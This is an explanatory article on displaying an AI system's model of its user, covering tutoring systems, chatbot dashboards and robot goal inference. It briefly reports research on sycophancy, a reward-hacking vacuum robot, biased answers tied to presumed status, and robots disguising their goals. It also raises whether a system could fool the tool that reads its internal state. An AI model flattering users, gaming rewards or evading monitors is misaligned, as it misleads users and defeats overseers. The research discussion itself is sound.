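# Making an AI system's model of its user visible in the interface

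## What is an AI system's model of its user?

A user model is the information about a user that a computer system holds and acts on. A tutoring program's record of the topics a student has mastered is a user model. So is a chatbot's estimate of a user's age, even if it exists only as numbers inside a neural network. Systems use these models to adapt to each user, so two people who enter the same words into the same search engine can get different results.

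Most user models are hidden, so a person who sees a recommendation or an answer has to guess what the system assumed about them. Since the 1990s, researchers have built interfaces that display the model so that the person can check it and, in some designs, correct it. They started with tutoring software and personalised web pages. Robots, game-playing agents and chatbots came later and pose a harder problem, because in many of them no programmer wrote the user model down.

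In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), the computer scientist Judy Kay gave an early definition of a user model as any "individual, dynamic and explicit model the system holds about the user". This definition suits a program that keeps its user model in a database, but it leaves out the subject of much recent work, neural networks whose representations of the user nobody has labelled.

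### What a user model can contain

A flight booking site's model of a user may include that she is a student, prefers cheap fares, wants to attend a wedding and will click the first result. These entries are of different kinds, and they can be wrong in different ways.

| Content | Entry in the flight search | What the entry could rest on | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute (who the person is) | "student" | A university email address | She graduated last year |
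| Preference (what she tends to favour) | "prefers cheap" | She sorted earlier searches by price | Her employer is paying this time |
| Inferred goal (what she wants, as the system concludes from indirect evidence) | "wants to attend a wedding" | Weekend dates and a search for formal clothes | She is going to a funeral |
| Predicted action (what she will do next) | "will click the first result" | She did so on her last three visits | She scrolls down to find a direct flight |

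Had she typed "I am going to a wedding", the site would hold a stated goal and would have had nothing to infer.

Accurate predictions of behaviour are weak evidence that a system has inferred a person's purpose correctly, because a predicted action can be right while the inferred goal is wrong. A travel site may infer that a woman travelling to a funeral is going to a wedding, and still correctly predict that she will click the first result. A developer who checks only the clicks will see a successful prediction, and the mistake will show up later, when the site offers her a discount on wedding gifts.

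The attributes a system assigns to its user can harm that user without any visible sign. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a demonstration in which a student asked a chatbot about travel from Boston to Hawaii while adjusting the user's socioeconomic status inside the system. The chatbot offered direct and indirect flights when the status was set high, but said that no direct flights existed when it was set low. A single demonstration doesn't show how often this happens, but a real traveller who received the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that it resulted from her presumed socioeconomic status.

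### User models and mental models

The traveller also has a mental model of the booking site. For example, she may think it lists the cheapest fares first when it ranks them by commission. Her model can be wrong even when the site's model of her is correct.

The term has long caused confusion. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a research review on what software users know, traced this to writers who meant different people's models, such as the user's or the software engineer's, and who did not make clear what the model represented. Some researchers had even used the term for their own picture of the user's memory limits. The review defined the user's mental model as an understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way. A person can "run" such a model by imagining an action before choosing what to do.

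Research on chatbots has made the phrase "users' mental models" ambiguous again, because it can now also mean the machine's models of its users. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, use it for people's ideas about AI companions, including the mistaken idea that a companion's responsiveness comes from a lasting self. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a large language model, the kind of text-trained network behind current chatbots, should teach people how it works over the course of a conversation. To do that well, it needs an estimate of what the user already knows, which they call its mental model of the user. They also use "mental model" for the understanding of the machine that the user builds during the conversation.

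"Theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else thinks or wants, raises a similar difficulty. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) describes mutual theory of mind, in which the person and the AI system each hold a theory of the other's mind and revise it from the other's feedback. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers who say AI systems have mental models are really describing predictions of behaviour, with no genuine mental states behind them. The term "user model" avoids that dispute because using it requires no view on whether machines have minds. It also covers facts such as age or nationality, which have little to do with mental states.

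The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* presents the design researcher Donald Norman's argument that designers cannot talk to users directly, so users build their mental model of a product from its "system image", meaning whatever the product shows them. Displaying an AI system's model of its user adds to that image, and may change what people think the system is doing.

### Explicit and latent user models

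An explicit user model is a named variable or a piece of text, such as a database field that reads "student: yes". People can look the entry up because someone named it. A latent user model is spread over a network's internal numbers, and people can read it only with extra tools.

Those internal numbers are the network's activations. A neural network converts its input into numbers and passes them through layers of simple calculations, and the activations are the intermediate results. They change with every input, while the weights, which are the multipliers in the calculations, are set during training and normally stay fixed afterward. A chatbot's input includes the conversation so far, so a remark about an exam next week can change many activations, though none of them is labeled "student".

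Researchers can train a probe to find out whether a network's activations contain information about the user. They collect activations from conversations in which they already know, for example, the user's age group, and fit a simple classifier to predict the group from the activations alone. They can also change the activations while the network runs to change its behaviour, which is known as steering.

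A latent model of the user sometimes seems to be apparent from a system's output, without any tools. Portuguese usually forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) describe a conversation in Portuguese in which ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping someone pick clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned a dress. They guessed that the network contains a gender feature whose value had flipped. They also conceded that the switch alone proves little, because the statistics of the training text would make it likely in any language model that processes enough of the conversation.

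Some user models are hard to classify as implicit or explicit. If a user has said earlier in a conversation that gravitational waves are new to her, the remark is still in the text that the chatbot processes, and Kim and colleagues count the use of it as an implicit model. They would count an organised graph of what the user understands and finds confusing as explicit. A chatbot can have both kinds at once, and the two may disagree. For example, a saved note may read "physics teacher" while the activations fit a beginner better, and a screen that shows only the note would not show the disagreement.

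### Beliefs about goals, and agents that learn from reward

A system can represent the user's goal as a probability distribution over candidate goals, instead of settling on one. The technical term for this distribution is a belief.

Say the booking site allows for three purposes and starts with probabilities of 0.5 for a wedding, 0.3 for business and 0.2 for a holiday. The traveller picks a flight out on Friday and back on Sunday. Suppose that 60% of wedding guests choose such dates, against 10% of business travellers and 30% of holidaymakers. The site multiplies each starting probability by the matching share, which gives 0.30, 0.03 and 0.06, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new belief is about 0.77 for a wedding, 0.08 for business and 0.15 for a holiday. This is Bayes' rule:

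P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

A screen that shows only "You are going to a wedding" omits the 23% probability assigned to the other options. The designers never put a funeral on the list, so no evidence can raise the probability of a funeral above zero, however the screen presents the numbers.

Other systems have no list of human goals. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in a state, which is the situation as represented in its inputs. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that its designers use to mark success. For a robot that learns to lay a table alongside a person, the state would include where the plates, the robot and the person are. Picking up a plate is an action, and each finished place setting might earn one point.

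The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight given to future rewards shrinks.

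None of these terms refers to a model of the person. During training, the state may represent her as just another moving object, and the robot can learn to keep out of her way without any component that predicts her movements. Some designs include such a component, called a partner model, and an interface can show its predictions. If the robot has only a policy, the designer first has to find out whether that policy contains any information about the person that the interface could show.

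### From hidden to editable

A hidden user model affects what the person gets, but the interface doesn't show it. A booking site could show part of its model with a line such as "Cheap fares for students" above the results. The model is inspectable if the traveller can open it and read its entries, ideally with the evidence for each. It is editable if she can delete the entry "student" and the site then acts on the change.

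A display of the user model is faithful when it shows what the system acts on, so that changing the content would change the system's behaviour. An interface can look open and still fail this test. For example, if a user deletes an entry and the system ranks fares as it did before, she has only changed what appears on the screen.

Kay called an open user model "scrutable". A later paper, *Scrutability of Intelligent Personal Assistants*, defines scrutability as the user's ability to study and modify the models behind personalisation. Kay explained the idea through an imaginary electronic newspaper, Mynews, which selects stories for a reader named Jane. If Jane wonders why a "Flipper" film is among her headlines, seeing the value stored for that interest would only partly explain it. She also needs a record of how the system arrived at that value. She may have rated several animal films highly,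 or ordered some from a service that passed the information on. Kay's strongest reason for scrutability was that people should feel in control. Someone who knows that a page has adapted to them will wonder what a different reader would see, and whether they are missing something.

Letting users see a system's model of them does not guarantee that they can use it. *How to give the user a sense of control*, a paper on a scrutable web tutor, reports that people could not effectively scrutinise how an earlier version, Tutor2, adapted to them. The developers completely redesigned the explanations for its successor, Tutor3.

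### Origins

Tutor3 is an example of adaptive hypermedia, which researchers developed in the 1990s by combining hypertext with user modelling. Its pages change with the reader's goals, knowledge and preferences. Compared with an expert, a novice might see an extra paragraph of explanation or links in a different order.

Tutoring software has gone furthest in opening the user model to the user. The program uses a student's answers, navigation choices and time spent on tasks to estimate what the student understands. This estimate is called a learner model. Bull and Kay (2013), in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, define an open learner model as one that the learner can access. They list several reasons for providing access: students can help make the model more accurate, may reflect on their own understanding, and have a right to see information stored about them.

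Most of the displays they describe are simple. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language, relies on hundreds of constraints, too many to show usefully, so the student sees six bars, one for each key element of the language. Green marks correct understanding, red marks incorrect understanding and white marks material not yet covered. An evaluation found learning benefits, especially among weaker students. OLMlets, a program that students used alongside lecture courses, put suspected misconceptions into words, such as "You may believe that denominators are added when adding fractions". A student can dispute a sentence like that more easily than a set of coloured bars, although the bars are easier to understand.

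Some tutoring systems let students change the learner model at will, while others negotiate the change or ask the student to answer a few questions first. This caution makes sense for knowledge, since students can be wrong about what they know. It would be odd for the flight site to require similar proof before accepting that the searcher was not going to a wedding.

All these systems had explicit models. In a 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg extended the idea to neural networks. They argued that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars and ovens do, with a live display beside the conversation. The display would cover the network's model of the person, which they called the User Model, and its model of itself, the System Model, which might include whether the chatbot is currently producing fiction or fact. They acknowledged precedents in Google's "Why This Ad" feature and the music service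 Pandora, but those offered information mainly on request and relied on features that people had defined. A closer comparison was the screen in a Tesla, which shows the cars and lanes that the system has detected. Engineers designed that model of the road into the car, whereas Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that neural networks form comparable models on their own.

They called this conjecture controversial and accepted that the opposing view, that language models are a haphazard collection of statistics, was plausible. Their case did not depend on the strong version of the conjecture, because a few readable features that influence behaviour would be enough for a useful dashboard, even if the rest of the network stayed obscure. Even unreliable features could be useful. The cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the sensors are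 fallible. A chatbot's display could likewise warn users when the system's estimate of whether they are an adult or a child is unstable.

They noted that a programmer might not enjoy seeing the system's estimate of her skill, even if it was accurate, and that displaying a user's inferred gender could cause trouble. A malicious user might also use the display to steer the chatbot towards harmful output, though they thought the benefits outweighed this risk. They ran no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a User Model in any large system.

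In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues presented TalkTuner, a working prototype that displays a chatbot's model of four user attributes in real time. In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), Viégas and Wattenberg expanded the proposal from monitoring to control. They cited research in which changing a network's internal representations altered its output in predictable ways, and they suggested that adjustable dashboards could help protect children. They left open which features belong on such a dashboard, saying that only extensive experimentation could settle the question.

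## Why show people what the system thinks they want?

The case for displaying a system's guess about a person's goal has five premises:

1. The system acts on a guess about what the person wants.
2. The guess is sometimes wrong.
3. The person can often tell that it is wrong.
4. The system's output alone does not reveal the mistake in time.
5. Seeing the guess lets the person correct it.

When all five are true, hiding the system's guess causes mistakes that the person could have prevented. But each is false in some situations, and a display takes up attention even when there is nothing to correct.

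### Testing the premises

Glassman (2023), in *Designing Interfaces for Human-Computer Communication*, points out that software can execute a button press or a line of code directly, and has to infer a meaning only when the request is ambiguous. Requests in everyday language are usually ambiguous. Even a clear instruction can misrepresent what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over.

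How often a system guesses wrong about its user depends on the task and the evidence it has. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked them to rate what two language models had inferred about their political views from the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4's inferences were somewhat accurate for 45% of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but someone who asks a chatbot mostly about coursework gives any model little evidence of their political views.

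In that study, the students judged whether the system was accurate. Glassman argues that only users can decide whether a system has understood them, because they have better access than anyone else to their own goals, values and circumstances. The traveller in the flight search knows that she is going to a funeral, but she may be less sure what she wants from a holiday. Glassman's conceptual framework allows for people to form intents in reaction to what a system shows them, and to revise those intents as they try to express them. Someone with no destination in mind who reads "You want a beach holiday" may go along with it, so her agreement would be weak evidence that the system had guessed correctly.

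How hard a mistake is to undo largely determines whether a person can catch it in time from the output. A traveller who gets a page of wedding hotels can scroll past them. She may find what she needs even if the site never understood her purpose, and Glassman argues that user studies are misleading if they make people keep re-explaining themselves after they have found it. For tasks like this, good behaviour from the system may be enough. The output is a poor guide when the mistake is an omission, as when the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, or when the system has already bought the ticket by the time she sees the result.

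A person can correct a visible guess only if she notices and understands it. She may be looking at another part of the screen, or be unable to distinguish the colours used to show it. Reading also takes mental effort, which people tend to conserve. A designer therefore has to weigh that effort against the mistakes that reading prevents.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

Mixed-initiative interfaces let either the person or the software take the next step. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a rule for when the software should act. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents the paper to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

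Horvitz demonstrated the rule in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. LookOut then offered a calendar view or a draft appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is its average value over the possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is:

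EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

The same formula, with different utilities, applies to asking the user and to doing nothing. Horvitz put utilities on a scale from zero to one, but the example below uses larger numbers, some negative, to make the losses easier to see.

| Option | Value if she wants an appointment | Value if she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
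| Act | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 |
| Ask | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act with a visible guess | 10 | −2 | 12p − 2 |

Without a visible guess, acting is better than asking when 20p − 10 is greater than 4, so the program should act only if p is above 0.7. Now suppose the program displays "Scheduling lunch with Ana on Tuesday" as it starts, and the user can stop it. If stopping early reduces the harm of a wrong action from 10 to 2, acting is better than asking when 12p − 2 is greater than 4, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

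Doing nothing is never the best choice in this example, because a question is worth 4 even to someone who doesn't want an appointment. Horvitz's general case has two thresholds. If an unwanted question is instead worth −2, a program that hides its guess should do nothing when p is below about 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.57, and act when p is above 0.57.

The fall in the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 also depends on the user catching every mistake. If she catches half of them, the threshold is 0.625. If she has stopped looking at the display, a program that acts at 0.5 serves her worse than one that asks, because acting is then worth 0 to her on average and asking is worth 4.

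Reading the display also takes effort. If the guess has a 90% chance of being right, showing it raises the expected utility of acting from 8 to 8.8. A user who loses 1 unit of utility by reading the display would be better off without it, because that loss exceeds the 0.8 gain. Showing the guess helps most when the system is unsure and mistakes are serious. A reliable system whose mistakes do little harm may not need a display.

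Horvitz recognised that the harm from a wrong guess depends on the situation. An unwanted action is worse for someone absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. On a large screen, a stray window covers less of the user's work, so the threshold can be lower. LookOut also had features that made wrong guesses less harmful. In its manual mode, users could hover over an icon to see what it would do. They could edit the details of an appointment before saving it, and when the program couldn't identify a specific day, it opened a view of the whole week. Users could also set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

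### Questions and movements that reveal the guess

A system that asks a question avoids acting on a wrong guess. The question also gives the person a clue about what the system has learned, but the clue can be misleading. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that learns to put away dishes by showing a person two movements and asking which she prefers. Suppose the robot has learned to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question about height may pair a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. A person seeing this pair will probably conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

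Habibian and colleagues changed how the robot selected its questions, so that its movements would also reflect what it had already learned. In a study with ten people, they prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but let it learn which shelf to use and how far back to put the cup. After twelve questions chosen only for how much the robot could learn from them, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. With the revised questions, they correctly identified the choice of cup as the preference it had not learned. In a separate study with ten other people, participants rated the robot's final behaviour about equally well under both methods. The revised questions did not detectably worsen the robot's learning, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

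A display can show at once what a series of questions reveals gradually. In simulations by Habibian and colleagues, working out what the robot had learned required remembering more than the latest question, though remembering the last three was enough. A display still has to simplify. The robot's belief covered a continuous range of possible preferences, which the researchers summarised with two numbers for each feature of the task, such as carrying height: the value the robot would be expected to choose and how uncertain that value was.

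Robots can also reveal a guess through movement. Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, having inferred that a person wants it. If its hand moves in a straight line, she may not know which cup it is heading for until it has almost arrived. A wider curve to the left would identify the left-hand cup sooner. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which helps an observer who doesn't know the goal to infer it quickly. Their experiments supported their prediction that the two can conflict.

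Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a movement could depart from what an observer would expect. Legibility increased within the limit, but movements beyond it confused novice users and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reported that legible and predictable motion improved performance on a physical task that people and robots did together, and raised ratings of trust or comfort. It also extended the method to help robots disguise their goals.

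Legible motion, in which a robot moves so that its goal is easy to infer, requires no reading, so it suits physical work where the person is already watching the robot. But it conveys only the goal the robot has selected. When the robot reaches for one of two cups, the person can't see that the other was almost as probable or what evidence decided the choice, and she has no written entry to edit.

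### Assistance games

Horvitz (2007) observed in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* that people who work together need a common understanding of their goals and of who will do what. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this kind of cooperation between a person and a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour.

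In the game, a parameter θ (theta) describes what the person wants. The person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on θ, but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a belief about θ, called its prior, and updates that belief as the person acts. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But suppose the robot gives every value of θ the same prior probability and interprets her choice as if she were alone. If she makes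 two paperclips, it will estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she has no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own items but gains her 3.2 on the robot's.

To teach a robot well, a person needs to know how it will respond to her choice, which depends on what it believes she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies, one for the person and one for the robot, that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief. In the theory, the person can work out that belief because she knows the robot's prior and has seen everything it has seen. Few people could do this with a real robot, but a display would show them its belief directly. For example, someone who can see that the robot is already almost certain she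 wants paperclips knows that she has to send a stronger signal to change its belief.

The theory also assumes that the person knows θ and that θ stays fixed, so it doesn't help someone who hasn't decided what she wants.

Even a person who knows both her goal and the robot's belief may be unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a game in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two block shapes. After two blocks, she can place the next one at the side or on top. Only the side is a good move for the shape she wants, but both moves are equally good for the other shape. A robot that interprets her moves as if she were working alone will therefore treat a block at the side as only twice as likely if she wants her shape. If it started with probability b for her shape, this move can raise the probability no higher than:

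2b / (1 + b)

If the probability b starts at 0.2, it rises to 0.33, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Neither of her moves can prevent that outcome when b starts below one third.

A display alone would only let her watch the robot go wrong. If she could also select the right shape on the screen, she would have a new way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose instead that the robot interpret her move as a deliberate signal. They prove that in a certain class of games, one move can then identify the goal whatever the robot's initial belief. This works when each goal has a distinct action that can signal it. That condition is plausible for a short list of shapes, but less so for the open-ended requests people make to chatbots.

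### Checking for flattery and manipulation

Users may have less reason to question a flattering answer than a wrong one, so a display that relies on them to make corrections offers little protection against flattery. A visible user model could also help outsiders, such as researchers, auditors or regulators, check how a system treats its users. The argument is that a system needs information about a person to tailor flattery or manipulation to them, and outsiders can look for misuse more easily if they can see that information.

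AI models can be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too much, without knowing anything about the individual user. Cheng (2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the users' questions mentioned manipulation. A system that approves of almost everyone could still have an accurate model of each user, so inspecting that model would not reveal the problem.

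Jain and colleagues asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from the students' two weeks of conversations. When the models were given a memory profile, a summary of details about the user, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Synthetic conversations that came from no real user also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable, so information about the user can't explain the whole effect.

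Their results on political views support the oversight argument more directly. In tests of two models, explanations of political topics reflected a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views accurately. The difference was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This is a problem for editable user models, because a student who corrects a wrong entry about her politics may then receive explanations that mirror her opinions more closely.

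Outsiders can detect sycophancy without seeing the user model, as Jain and colleagues did by comparing answers. Access to the user model would help them find the cause of the sycophancy, because they could change one entry at a time and see which changes affected the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a related method with synthetic personas. It separately varies whether the profile matches the user and whether the earlier conversation contains personal material, to distinguish the effect of the user's identity from that of the wider social context.

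Auditors can run some checks only if they can see what a system has stored about a user. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether chatbots with long-term memory will confirm plausible but false claims about what they have stored. To run the same check on a real account, an auditor would need to know what the memory contains. That would expose personal information, so audits would require the user's consent or accounts created for testing.

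Showing people the system's model of them matters more when the system could use it to manipulate them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compares the risk from personalised chatbots to political microtargeting, in which campaigns tailor messages to narrow groups of voters. If a chatbot recommended expensive products more often to users it had classified as lonely, those users would see only a friendly recommendation. A regulator could find the pattern by changing that classification and comparing the recommendations.

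Viégas and Wattenberg also suggest that measurements of a chatbot's internal state could help society decide which limits to set for chatbots, just as speedometers work alongside speed limits. One thing to measure might be a negative judgement of the user. In a widely reported conversation, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone, "You have not been a good user." If researchers could find a feature in the network that corresponds to such judgements, Viégas and Wattenberg would highlight it on the dashboard, like a car's low-fuel warning light. They also ask whether a system could learn to fool the tool that reads its internal state, which would leave both users and regulators relying on a false reading.

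## How does a robot infer a person's goal, and how can it display the guess?

A joystick moves in two directions, while an assistive robot arm may have seven joints. Steering the arm to a cup takes concentration, so in many systems the robot shares the work. It infers what the person is reaching for and adds its own movement to hers, usually as a weighted average:

command = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's action

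The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's share of control. If α is 0.4 and the person tries to move the arm left at 10 cm per second while the robot tries to move it right at the same speed, the arm moves left at 2 cm per second. So when the robot guesses her goal wrong, the arm is harder to steer, and she may not know why.

The user model in these systems is an explicit list of possible goals with a probability for each, so a designer can base the display on those probabilities.

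### From joystick input to belief

After each input, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as the flight site did with travel dates. If each input depends only on the goal and the current state, the probability of all the inputs given a goal g is a product with one term per input. The old belief already contains every term except the newest, so the robot needs only one multiplication per goal before the usual rescaling:

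new belief in g ∝ old belief in g × P(input | state, g)

Treating inputs as independent is a simplification. Someone who holds the stick to the left for a second may produce hundreds of nearly identical readings, and a robot that counts each one as new evidence can become certain too quickly.

To find P(input | state, g), the robot needs a model of how people steer. The common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people usually pick good actions but sometimes pick poor ones:

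P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_g(s, a′))

Here Q_g(s, a) scores action a in state s for someone who wants goal g, for example by how close the action brings the arm to the goal. The sum runs over all the actions a′ that the person could take. The parameter β (beta) sets how strongly she favours higher-scoring actions. Suppose she wants a high shelf and can only push up or down, and pushing up scores one point more. She pushes up with probability 0.5 if β is 0, 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.95 if β is 3. When β is 0, the robot treats her inputs as random and learns nothing from them. When β is very high, one slip of the thumb can overturn the robot's belief about her goal.

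Suppose a robot is holding a cup in front of two shelves and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the person's goal. The person pushes up three times. Someone who wants the upper shelf would make each push with probability 0.8, and someone who wants the lower shelf with probability 0.3. (The last two numbers need not add up to 1, because they describe the same input under different goals.)

| Push | Upper shelf: old belief × 0.8 | Lower shelf: old belief × 0.3 | New belief in upper shelf |
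|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

A screen that reads "Upper shelf: 95%" takes its number from the belief that guides the arm, so it is faithful by construction.

### A goal that is not on the list

A display can show the robot's estimate accurately even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the person wants a third shelf, above the other two, that the designers left off the list. Her three pushes produce the same calculation, and the screen shows 95% for a shelf she does not want. Further pushes of the same kind bring the figure closer to 100%.

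The robot can be just as confident when the person's pushes fit neither listed shelf. If each push had a probability of 0.08 for the upper shelf and 0.03 for the lower one, the belief after three pushes would again be 0.95, because the ratio is unchanged. The robot's probability for the three pushes together, however, would fall from 0.27 to 0.00027. That drop is a sign that something is missing from the list, but it disappears when the robot rescales its belief to add up to 1.

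In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot arm programmed to recognize only two goals. When they steered the arm along the best path to a third goal, the probability it assigned to one of the two quickly rose to 1. A controller that gave the robot more authority as this probability rose would have left the user with no control.

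One remedy is for the robot to infer β together with the person's objective instead of treating β as a fixed number, as in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). If some objective on the list explains her actions well, the robot infers a high β for it. If β is low for every objective, the list is more likely to be incomplete than she is to be acting almost at random. The robot can then stop and ask, or disregard the input.

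They tested this on preferences about how to carry a cup of coffee. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from the laptop. When participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a concern the robot could not represent, β was low for every objective.

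The method was less reliable when participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from one such path that the laptop was what mattered. The third shelf poses the same problem because pushing up is also a sensible way to reach the upper shelf, so β would stay high until the person tried to steer past the upper shelf. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to be more common when the robot can represent more objectives, since one of them is more likely to fit by chance.

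Zurek and colleagues applied the idea to shared control. For each known goal, they estimated β as:

β = t × k / (2 × extra cost)

In this formula, t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act. The extra cost is the cost of the person's path so far plus the best way to finish it, minus the cost of the best path from the start. After 10 steps in three dimensions, an extra cost of 5 gives a β of 3, and an extra cost of 60 gives 0.25. The person's share of control is 1/β, up to a maximum of 1, so she would have a third of the control in the first case and all of it in the second.

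In their user study, 11 people steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was missing from the robot's list, they used less effort and made smaller errors than with standard blending, mainly because the robot didn't interfere. They then demonstrated each missing task five times. After learning from these demonstrations, the robot reduced the effort of pouring from a cup compared with unassisted control. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could mistake very erratic steering towards a known goal for a new goal. This matters for assistive robots because a tremor may make a person's steering erratic even when their goal is ordinary.

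Displaying the estimate of β would also be useful. "Upper shelf: 95%, but your movements fit it poorly" is a better warning than the percentage alone.

A more recent approach lets the list of possible goals grow. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, gave a language model a written description of the scene and had it repeatedly propose goals such as "open the oven". The more often the model proposed a goal, the higher that goal's starting probability. Joystick input then updated the probabilities, which were capped at 0.95 so that the robot could not become certain of any goal. If the input pointed away from every proposed goal, the robot stopped helping, and the language model used that failure when it proposed the next set.

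Twelve participants tried the system on tabletop tasks. They succeeded about as often and as quickly as with unassisted control but spent less time steering, and 11 of them preferred the system to the alternatives. One alternative was CASPER, a 2025 system that makes a single guess at the goal and carries out the task once the user confirms it. Participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". A request for confirmation shows the user the inferred goal, but a system that often guesses wrong repeatedly distracts her.

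A list that grows can still omit the person's goal. Fu and colleagues generally discard goals that the language model proposes only once, which saves computation but could remove the person's actual goal if it is unusual. Recognising a task also does not establish that the robot can perform it reliably, as *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) points out. A person who reads "Open the oven: 95%" could easily mistake the robot's confidence in its guess for the chance that the oven will open.

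### Showing the goal and the path

Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, studied whether people would let a robot do more of the work if they could see how it planned to help. Their robot inferred the person's goal with a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state can change over time with set probabilities and only its effects are observable. The hidden state was the grasp the person had in mind, and the observable effects were the person's commands.

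An object can have several possible grasps, so the robot added up their probabilities. If it gave 0.30 to taking a mug by the handle and 0.25 to taking it by the rim, the mug would have a probability of 0.55 even though neither grasp reached one half. The update has one more step than the shelf example, because it allows for a change of mind:

new belief in x ∝ P(input | x) × Σ old belief in x′ × P(change from x′ to x)

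Brooks and Szafir set the chance of switching to another grasp of the same object at 1% per time step, and the chance of switching objects at zero. That suited an experiment in which each participant was told which object to pick up. At home, a person who changed her mind would have to give enough new input to outweigh all her earlier input. In the shelf example, bringing the belief from 95% back to 50% would take three equally informative pushes in the other direction.

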